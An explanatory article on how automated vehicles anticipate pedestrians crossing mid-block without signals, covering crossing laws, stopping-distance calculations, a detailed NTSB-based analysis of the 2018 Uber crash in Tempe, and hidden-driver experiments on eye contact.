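# How automated vehicles anticipate pedestrians who cross mid-block without signals

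## What a mid-block crossing is and why a signal makes the vehicle's task easier

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose computer system does all the driving on a given trip, with or without a person on board. A mid-block crossing is one that a pedestrian makes between junctions, either at a painted crosswalk or where the road has no pedestrian markings. If the crossing is also unsignalised, no traffic light controls when the vehicle and the pedestrian go. The AV's software then has to estimate whether a person at the roadside will step out, when, and along what path, in time for the vehicle to brake.

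Human drivers have the same problem, but they have some help that an AV lacks. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, describe a "silent agreement" between driver and pedestrian, which rests on eye contact and on the driver's view of the pedestrian's head and body. Without a driver, the vehicle has to get the same information from the postures and movements its sensors capture. Kalatian and Farooq also think mid-block crossings will probably become more common as AVs spread, because pedestrians will learn that a rule-obeying vehicle stops for them.

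### Three settings that studies often mix

At a signalised crossing, lights give vehicles and pedestrians separate turns. At a marked crosswalk without signals, the paint shows drivers where to expect pedestrians and usually gives pedestrians priority. On an unmarked stretch of road without signals, a pedestrian might step out anywhere.

Researchers do not always distinguish mid-block crossings from other unsignalised crossings. Kalatian and Farooq (2020), in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, refer to "mid-block crosswalks" in one place and unsignalised crossings in another, and the earlier work they review includes both junctions without lights and unmarked mid-block sites. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, introduce their problem as one of unsignalised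 intersections. Their data come from a single crossing path beside a busy bus station at the University of Michigan, where sensors on university buses recorded 2,973 encounters with pedestrians. In their simulation based on these data, the vehicle approaches at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

Bus drivers on a crowded campus expect people in the road, and at 18 km/h they can stop within a few metres. Someone crossing a four-lane road at night, far from any crosswalk, meets faster traffic and drivers who don't expect pedestrians. A result from the campus may not hold on the four-lane road, so whether the road had markings, how fast the traffic moved and who had priority matter for every experiment.

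In American law, an "unmarked crosswalk" is the unpainted continuation of the sidewalk across a junction, so the term does not cover mid-block crossings.

### What the signal settles

A traffic light determines when and where people will cross and who goes first. On red, the vehicle stops at a painted line whether or not anyone is waiting, so its software doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do. On green, it can treat the people at the kerb as likely to stay there. The vehicle mostly has to recognise a lamp, whose position a map can store in advance, and the amber phase gives warning of the stop before anyone steps into the road.

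An AV needs some ability to predict pedestrians even at signals. Some people cross on red, and others start on time but walk slowly and are still in the road when traffic gets a green light. A turning vehicle can also have a green light while pedestrians in its path have a walk signal. However, an unexpected pedestrian at a signal is departing from a known pattern, and usually appears at a known place.

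Speed also separates these cases from the mid-block one. In *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the association of US state road safety offices, Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026) found that in recent years about 1.1 per cent of pedestrian crashes with a turning vehicle were fatal, against 11.9 per cent of those in which the vehicle was not turning. They attribute the difference to the higher speed of vehicles going straight ahead, as vehicles normally are when they reach a mid-block crossing. Of the crashes in which the pedestrian dashed or darted into the road, 6 per cent were fatal.

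### Where pedestrians die

In 2024, the latest year with official US figures, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Of these, 73 per cent died away from intersections, 18 per cent at intersections, and 9 per cent at other places such as shoulders, parking lanes, sidewalks and medians.

Jackson and colleagues use the same federal database and get 74.6 per cent, or 5,279 deaths. Their figure differs from NHTSA's because NHTSA classifies deaths by where the pedestrian was, and puts shoulders, medians and similar places in a separate category even when they are close to a junction. The table in Jackson and colleagues has almost no deaths in its "other" column, so both of its main shares are higher. In their data, the share away from intersections has stayed between 73 and 77 per cent since 2015. They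 project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, a fall of 7 per cent, but the state counts used for that projection do not yet include where people died.

Deaths recorded as "not at an intersection" include more than mid-block crossings. About a sixth of the deaths on roads of known type happened on interstates and other freeways, where the dead include stranded motorists, construction workers and tow truck drivers. Other victims were walking along a road rather than crossing it; 62 per cent of all the deaths occurred where there was no sidewalk. The mid-block share must therefore be well below three quarters, but neither publication reports it separately.

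The figures don't measure the risk of a single crossing either. That would require knowing how often people cross in each kind of place, and as Jackson and colleagues point out, the United States has no good national data even on how far people walk. The figures do show that an AV that handled pedestrians well only at junctions would leave most of the problem unsolved. Of the deaths on roads of known type, 63 per cent happened on arterials, the main through routes of a town or region. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) names wide arterials and sparse crosswalks as features that encourage people to cross mid-block. Most of the deaths also happened in the dark, 76 per cent in NHTSA's count.

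### Who has priority without a signal

In California, who must yield at a mid-block crossing without a signal depends on whether the crossing is marked. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in any marked crosswalk, including one in the middle of a block, and in unmarked crosswalks at intersections. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb and walk into the path of a vehicle that is too close.

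Everywhere else, Section 21954 of the same code requires the pedestrian to yield to any vehicle "so near as to constitute an immediate hazard", but it does not relieve the driver of the duty to exercise due care for any pedestrian on the roadway. A driver who sees someone crossing in the wrong place and has room to slow down cannot drive on just because the pedestrian should have waited.

California also still bans some mid-block crossings but has given up most enforcement of the ban. Section 21955 forbids crossing outside a crosswalk between two neighbouring junctions that both have signals. Under a reform passed in 2022, police may stop a pedestrian for this, or for failing to yield under section 21954, only when a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. Santos and colleagues call the change a partial decriminalisation.

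New York City went further with the City Council's *Local Law No. 98 of 2024*, which took effect in February 2025 and ended a prohibition dating from 1958, according to CBS News in *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City*. The council's bill summary, *NYC Council Introduction 346* (2024), states that pedestrians may cross at any point and against traffic signals without committing a violation. People who cross outside a crosswalk or against the light must still yield to those who have the right of way, as CityLand explains in *Council Passes Bill Legalizing Jaywalking*. A spokesperson for the mayor told ABC News, in *Crossing against the light?*, that they may also still be liable in civil suits. The same report lists Denver, Kansas City, Nevada and Virginia among other places that have decriminalised jaywalking.

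Great Britain has no jaywalking offence, and people on foot may cross almost any road except a motorway. *The Highway Code*, the official rules and advice for road users, changed in January 2022 to include a "hierarchy of road users" with those most at risk in a collision at the top. The change also gave pedestrians new priority at particular places. Under Rule H2, which Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code* reproduces, drivers should give way to people crossing or waiting to cross a road the driver is turning into, and to people waiting at a zebra crossing (a striped crosswalk, normally without traffic signals). Pedestrians have no such priority between junctions and away from zebra crossings, where the code advises them to go straight across when it is safe. The hierarchy, which Cycling UK explains as greater power bringing greater responsibility, still applies to drivers there.

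A 2025 Washington State law lets cities create "shared streets" with a 10-mile-per-hour speed limit, where jaywalking rules do not apply and pedestrians have the right of way along the whole street, according to The Urbanist.

These rules give AV designers only limited guidance. On an ordinary unmarked stretch of road in California, New York City or Great Britain, the vehicle generally has priority over someone who has yet to step out. But the pedestrian may misjudge the traffic or not care about the rule, and the driver is still expected to respond under California's duty of care. The statute doesn't define "immediate hazard" by a distance or a number of seconds, so engineers have to choose their own threshold. It was never very safe to assume that a person standing opposite a red pedestrian signal, or halfway between two crosswalks, will stay put because stepping out is illegal, and the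 repeals make that assumption weaker still.

### The three stages of a crossing

Kalatian and Farooq divide the encounter into three parts, and the division is useful for locating what went wrong in a given case. In their 2021 paper the parts are these:

- **Waiting.** The pedestrian stands on the sidewalk until the moment seems right. Wait time is the time from when a person is ready to cross until that person leaves the kerb.
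- **The path.** The pedestrian walks a certain line across the road, at a pace that depends on the approaching vehicle, the geometry of the road and conditions such as light. Estimating the person's positions over the next seconds is called trajectory prediction.
- **The vehicle's response.** The vehicle anticipates what the pedestrian will do and acts on it, for instance by yielding, which means slowing or stopping so that the other party can go first.

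Kalatian and Farooq's 2020 paper has a slightly different form of the same scheme, with two parts for the pedestrian and a driver or vehicle that reacts to what it observes and predicts. The scheme is a simplification, as they say. The vehicle's response starts before the other two stages finish. To be gentle, it has to begin while the pedestrian is still waiting, and a pedestrian who sees the vehicle slow down may step out sooner. The scheme also leaves out second lanes, other traffic and other pedestrians.

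One stage of a vehicle's response to a pedestrian can fail while another works. A vehicle may have excellent brakes but no good estimate of the pedestrian's path. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian but did not predict where she was going. A vehicle may also predict paths well for people already in the road but have no estimate of when someone at the kerb will start to cross. Models of wait time try to provide that estimate.

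### Time to arrival and gap acceptance

A pedestrian's decision to cross depends partly on time to arrival, the number of seconds an approaching vehicle would need to reach the pedestrian's crossing line at its present speed. A car 70 m away at 50 km/h has a time to arrival of about five seconds. If the driver brakes, the car arrives later or stops before the line.

Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in the gap before an approaching vehicle arrives. Someone who needs five seconds to cross a road will probably wait if a car is five seconds away, because that leaves no margin. If the car is eight seconds away, many people would cross. Chen and colleagues cite earlier regression work in which gap size, the number of people waiting and the pedestrian's age all influenced the decision. In studies that Kalatian and Farooq review, people standing on a median accepted shorter gaps than people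 at the kerb, and older participants chose more gaps that were unsafe at their slow walking speed.

These findings are more useful for traffic engineering than for driving a vehicle. Chen and colleagues observed in 2017 that an approaching vehicle could not detect a pedestrian's age or gender, so a model that needs them as inputs was hard to use on the road. The vehicle can measure its own speed and distance, and therefore calculate its time to arrival.

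### A worked example

Take a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s. Suppose that 0.5 seconds pass between the moment the software has grounds to brake and the moment the brakes bite. The distance the car needs in order to stop is the distance it covers during the delay plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The vehicle travels 7 m during the delay. A hard stop at 7 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on a dry road, takes about 14 m more, or 21 m in all. A stop comfortable for passengers, at 2 m/s², takes 48 m after the delay, or about 55 m in all.

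Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, 2 m to the side of the strip of road that the car will pass over. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the person enters that strip 1.4 seconds after stepping off, and the car covers 20 m in that time. If the car was 20 m away at the first step, even a hard stop starting at that moment would take it about a metre past the crossing line. It would reach the line at roughly 12 km/h with the pedestrian in front of it.

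Not every step off the kerb leads to a conflict. The strip is about 2 m wide, and the pedestrian occupies it from 1.4 to 2.9 seconds after stepping off. A car that holds its speed arrives during that interval only if it was between 20 and 40 m away when the pedestrian stepped off. A car 55 m away would pass behind the pedestrian about a second after they left the strip. Chen and colleagues call this margin the time advantage, the time between one road user leaving the shared space and the other arriving in it.

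A comfortable stop takes 55 m, so a car in the dangerous range, 20 to 40 m away, cannot stop comfortably if it starts braking only when the person steps off the kerb. It would have to brake harder, from about 3 m/s² at 40 m, rising to the limit of its tyres at 20 m. To stop comfortably, the car must start to respond 1 to 2.5 seconds before the first step, while the person is still on the kerb.

Speed changes this a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for the near end of the range, where the pedestrian would reach the car's path at the same moment as the car.

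| Car's speed | Hard stop | Comfortable stop | Distance covered before the pedestrian enters the path | Lead needed before the first step for a comfortable stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 55 m | 20 m | 2.5 s |
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 22 m | 12 m | 1.2 s |
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 4 m | 7 m | 6 m | 0.2 s |

At 30 km/h, the car can still stop in time by braking hard after the pedestrian has moved. At 10 miles per hour, on one of Washington's shared streets, gentle braking is almost enough, so the car has little need to anticipate the pedestrian. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' simulated vehicle, which travels at 18 km/h, so their results may not apply to faster roads.

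The delay, braking rates and walking speed are assumed round numbers, and the walking speed is the least certain. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which people walked more slowly mid-block than at signalised intersections, and another in which people over 65 were the slowest and a long wait made people walk faster. At 1 m/s, the pedestrian takes 2 seconds to reach the car's path, which gives the car another 8 m, but then stays in the path for 2 seconds instead of 1.4. If the pedestrian runs, the car has well under a second of warning. It can have none if a parked car hides the pedestrian until they step out.

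A vehicle that braked early for everyone standing near a kerb would not need to predict who will cross, but it would often brake unnecessarily, because most people at the side of a road are waiting for a bus, talking, or content to let the car pass. Chen and colleagues warn that an overly conservative strategy wastes time and causes congestion. They add that such a vehicle could still pass a standard test of emergency braking, since the test they describe checks only whether the brakes respond when a single pedestrian suddenly appears.

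## The 2018 Tempe crash: the car detected the pedestrian but did not predict her path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with an automated vehicle. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself with software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

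The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her, at intervals of about a second or less.

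### The road and the median

Herzberg was crossing the northbound side of the avenue from the median towards the right-hand kerb. She had to cross the space where two left-turn lanes begin, then two through lanes and a bicycle lane, a total of 51 feet (15.5 m). The car was travelling in the right through lane at or just under the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

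An X-shaped area of red brick on the median looked like a footpath but did not lead to a crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) to the north, at Curry Road, and the next was 2,700 feet to the south. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing and directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The two closest to the crash site faced the road, so a person already standing on the bricks would have been behind them. After the crash, the city added signs facing the other way and replaced the bricks with rocks. Investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median.

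Few people walked along this stretch of road, but Uber had good reason to expect people to cross mid-block. A 24-hour count found 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the road, on a day when a nearby concert had probably raised the number, and the ten-year crash history listed no pedestrian casualties. However, Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators' training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians.

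### What the software predicted

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software used their data to track each object, classify it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predict its path.

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was then about 10 feet from the median kerb, and the car was 350 feet (107 m) away at 44 mph. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² after half a second's delay, the car would have needed about 108 m to stop. If the software had predicted her path immediately, the car could have stopped in time by braking slightly harder. The table follows the NTSB timeline.

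| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar treats her as a new object, with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | New class, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Same class as before, so history and goal both count |
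| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static or along the left lane | Each change removes the history again |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | New class, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Same class as before |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering round her no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
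| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Delay ends; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed from 44 mph only because its route included a right turn at Curry Road.

### How a change of class erased her movement

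The software predicted an object's path from its goal, which depended on the object's class, and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", treated it as stationary, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

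Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its history. A single position gives no direction or speed, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When her class stayed the same from one reading to the next, the software had some history to use, but it also used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move up the left lane, at right angles to her direction of walking. Neither prediction put her in front of the car.

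At 1.5 seconds before impact, the error also affected the steering. The software took Herzberg for a stationary object and planned to pass to her right, the direction in which she was walking.

Her real movement was easy to extrapolate. The lane widths and times in the NTSB report place her about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, 20 feet at 3.9 seconds and 33 feet at 1.5 seconds. She was walking steadily at a little under 6 feet per second (1.7 m/s). A straight line through the first two positions puts her about 42 feet from the kerb at impact, and the car's lane ran from 33 to 47 feet. Software that kept her past positions and ignored how it classified her could have forecast the collision almost four seconds before it happened. The car was then 243 feet (74 m) away and could have stopped by braking at about 3 m/s², even after half a second's delay.

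This calculation was made in hindsight. Sensor readings are noisy, and the software has to make such forecasts for every object near the road without braking for all of them. Still, the calculation shows that the car had usable information about her path, and later trajectory models, including Kalatian and Farooq's, use a pedestrian's past positions.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, though that classification alone would not have solved the problem. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so its predictions did not start from the possibility that they might cross. It could still project a mid-block path from a person's observed speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

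### Did the car fail to see her?

According to its radar and lidar records, the car detected Herzberg, although people often say it "did not see" her. Nothing stood between her and the car in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, unlike in the 2026 Santa Monica collision, where a double-parked car hid a child.

The video may explain why the idea took hold, because it makes the road look darker than it was. In the recordings from a dashboard camera and the software's own forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first. Radar and lidar do not need street lighting, and NTSB investigators who went there at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 m). The officer was driving at 5 mph in a planned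 test, so the result is better evidence about the lighting than about when a driver at 45 mph would have noticed someone.

Beene and Levin (2019) came closer in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian...*, where they reported that the car was not programmed to recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but its accounts of the consequences differ. One passage says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere the NTSB states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which fits better with the rule about projecting a path from observed speed. On that reading, the lack of a crosswalk explains the missing goal but not the wrong classifications. A person walking beside a bicycle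 may have been a difficult shape to classify.

### A second's delay, then no emergency braking

The software had special rules for emergencies, defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk).

In an emergency, the software first held back its braking for one second. During this "action suppression" it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked up to its limits if that would still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

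Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, in which the software would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Such braking can cause rear-end collisions. Another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, although the investigators did not link those crashes to false alarms.

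But the two rules worked badly together. The delay began only when the car already needed to brake harder than its limits allowed. If a real pedestrian was still in the lane a second later, the car was closer and needed to brake even harder, so the delay led almost inevitably to the gentle slowdown. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

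### How much speed full braking could have removed

Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that stretch of road. Braking at that rate for 1.2 seconds would slow the car from 43 mph to 19 mph. The reduction in speed by the point of impact would have been larger, because a braking car takes longer to get there and keeps slowing on the way.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Its speed on arrival follows from:

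speed on arrival² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Only the slowing for the planned turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| 0.71 g, building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | 31 to 35 mph |
| 0.71 g, building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later jerk limit) | 23 mph |
| 0.92 g, after half a second | 27 mph |
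| 0.92 g, after 0.2 seconds | 14 mph |
| 0.92 g, immediately | Stops a metre or two short |

The last row is an ideal case, and its margin is about as small as the rounding in the recorded times. But even if the car had lost half a second, it would have hit Herzberg with about half the energy. The second row shows that removing the delay and the ban on emergency braking would have helped little, because the jerk limit would still have kept the brakes from building up force in time. Full braking in the 0.2 seconds left after the delay would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

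Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the car would have hit her. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

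The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's system was also designed to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at that moment. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, gives the result some support. On a closed course, a car of the same model travelling at the same speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

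### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

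The investigators judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. They put the last moment for full braking at about two seconds before impact. This estimate is cautious because they appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact at unreduced speed, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that doesn't slow down.

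The NTSB also found that Uber's management contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

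The last two factors were Herzberg's own conduct and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of AV testing. Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, in front of an approaching car, where Arizona law required her to yield. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. The investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake, and they said only that drugs might have played a role. Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept an operator in the car.

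The NTSB listed the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path among its findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber did not manage adequately, but did not include it in the probable cause. It reasoned that software under development will fail, so the safety of a test depends on the protections around it. Uber's protections had been a second operator, supervision of the operators and Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the company had removed or neglected all of them. This is a fair way to judge a test programme, but a bad prediction would matter much more in an AV with no operator to make up for it.

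The NTSB does not assign legal fault. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Uber's revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car. The revised software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and treated a mid-block crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's braking system on.

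Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The company told the NTSB that this version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. According to Uber, the car would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

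The claim is plausible, since her walking path alone would have given almost as much warning. But Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, where stopping distances are short and the software can wait longer before braking.

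### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing AVs on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. They were voluntary, and only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review the applications. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

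The NTSB (2019) sent these recommendations in letters dated 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) answered in March that it did not think mandatory reports were appropriate at that time, because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety. It described voluntary disclosure as the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable. But in April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations to NHTSA as open, with an "unacceptable response".

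A spokesman for Arizona's governor said in November 2019 that the state would review the recommendations (Arizona Public Radio, 2019). More than six years later, the NTSB listed both as still awaiting a response.

The other two recommendations are closed. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the one to the motor vehicle administrators was closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024. Uber had expected its safety management system to be fully in place by 2024, but it sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

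## Experiments with hidden drivers: what the loss of eye contact changes

Pedestrians also have to predict what vehicles will do, and many researchers believe they do it partly by looking at the driver. Robert (2019), in *The Future of Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*, says making eye contact is among the first things most people do when they want to cross and a vehicle is coming, because it helps them make sure the driver has seen them. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians first judge the vehicle's speed and distance, then look for a glance or a wave that confirms their judgement, especially if the situation is ambiguous. When the driver's seat is empty, pedestrians lose that confirmation, and with it the "silent agreement" that Kalatian and Farooq describe.

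Eye contact might show a pedestrian that the driver has seen them, or that the driver will yield, although a driver can look straight at someone and keep going. It might also only make the pedestrian feel safer, without changing what they do. A survey about feelings therefore cannot establish that anyone would cross differently, and an experiment that measures crossing decisions can miss a change in how safe people feel.

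### A driver disguised as a car seat

In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car because, in 2015, California did not allow cars on public streets without a human operator in the driver's seat. The driver wore a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, looked out through black fabric, and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The researchers completed the disguise with mock sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because a hidden person does what the participants believe a machine is doing.

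The team filmed 67 people on the Stanford campus, 49 where a parking lot exit crossed a sidewalk and 18 at a traffic circle with many cyclists. A coordinator radioed the driver so that the car reached the sidewalk just as a pedestrian did. On the first day, the driver drove conservatively. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved forward again as the pedestrian was about to cross.

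Of the 30 people who gave interviews, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone still walked in front of it, and only two of the 67 pedestrians clearly avoided doing so by walking round it. Both met the car on the second day, as it was restarting after a full stop, and both looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. Other pedestrians briefly slowed or stopped when the car restarted. So the lack of a visible driver mattered mainly when the car's movement was confusing. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that pedestrians coped because they are already used to drivers they can't see, for example at night.

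Crossing was easy in this setting because pedestrians had priority at the parking-lot exit and cars had to stop there. On an unmarked road with traffic at 50 km/h, a pedestrian who misreads the car has much less chance to correct the mistake. The researchers also made no comparison runs with a visible driver, so their finding that people crossed normally rests on their own judgement of the videos.

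### The Delft experiment on crossing decisions

*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) included the comparison that the Stanford study lacked. The researchers closed a road without a crosswalk at the edge of the Delft University of Technology campus and had 24 students face an approaching Toyota Prius 20 times each. In most runs, a fake driver sat behind the wheel while the passenger drove with a joystick. The fake driver made eye contact, read a newspaper, or ignored the pedestrian in a car with "self-driving" signs. In the remaining runs, an ordinary driver drove and watched the road.

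Participants stood with their backs to the road until the car was 70 m away, then turned and walked to the kerb. The ethics committees did not let them enter the road, so they took a step forward at the first moment they would cross and a step back at the last moment they would. The step back marked each person's critical gap, the shortest time to the car's arrival at which they would still start to cross.

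| Person in the driver's seat | Car's speed at the step back | Critical gap, car from the left | Critical gap, car from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driver, watching the road | 16 km/h | 5.7 s | 5.5 s |
| Fake driver, making eye contact | 12 km/h | 7.4 s | 7.4 s |
| Fake driver, reading a newspaper | 12 km/h | 7.6 s | 7.0 s |
| Fake driver, inattentive; signs on hood and door | 12 km/h | 7.5 s | 7.7 s |
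| Fake driver, inattentive; sign on roof | 12 km/h | 7.2 s | 7.1 s |

The real driver seems to have made people bolder, but that car also went faster, because the joystick was hard to control. A faster car at the same distance arrives sooner, so the first row is not a fair comparison with the rest. The critical gap did not differ significantly among the four joystick versions. People wanted 0.2 seconds more in front of the newspaper than in front of a driver who looked at them when the car came from the left, and 0.4 seconds less when it came from the right. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but the results show no sign of a large one.

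Stress didn't differ significantly either, and averaged 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers asked after each run what had mattered, participants named 736 factors in all. Speed came up 240 times, distance 204 times, and eye contact or its absence 28 times.

In the final questionnaire, 19 of the 20 participants who had noticed the newspaper said it had influenced their decision. Six said they had stepped back earlier because of it, but the measured gaps do not show this. Of the 20 people whose answers were audible on the recordings, only nine thought the car had driven itself in some or all of the runs. This weakens the experiment as a test of attitudes to AVs. It matters less for eye contact, since a human driver behind a newspaper doesn't make eye contact either.

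### How close a car must be before its driver's eyes are visible

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, asked whether pedestrians can see the driver's eyes. They photographed a car from six distances between 5 and 30 m, in nine kinds of light including glare, shade and night, and showed the photographs online to two groups of 180 people. One group said whether the car had a driver, and the other said where the driver was looking.

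Before the test, 66 per cent of the participants said they try to make eye contact when they cross without traffic lights, and 79 per cent believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. When they were shown photographs of a car at 15 m, 91 per cent of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see". Even at 5 m, the figure was about 60 per cent. People who named a direction were right 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. At 25 m, about 90 per cent could not tell whether the car had a driver. After the test, 53 per cent still believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen.

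A car at 50 km/h covers its last 30 m in 2.2 seconds and its last 15 m in 1.1. The pedestrian in the earlier example needs 2.9 seconds from the kerb to get clear of the car's path. If the car keeps its speed, the driver's face therefore becomes visible only when it is too late to start crossing. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to cross based on the car's movement and explain the decision afterwards. When a car slows after they look towards the windscreen, they believe their look made it stop.

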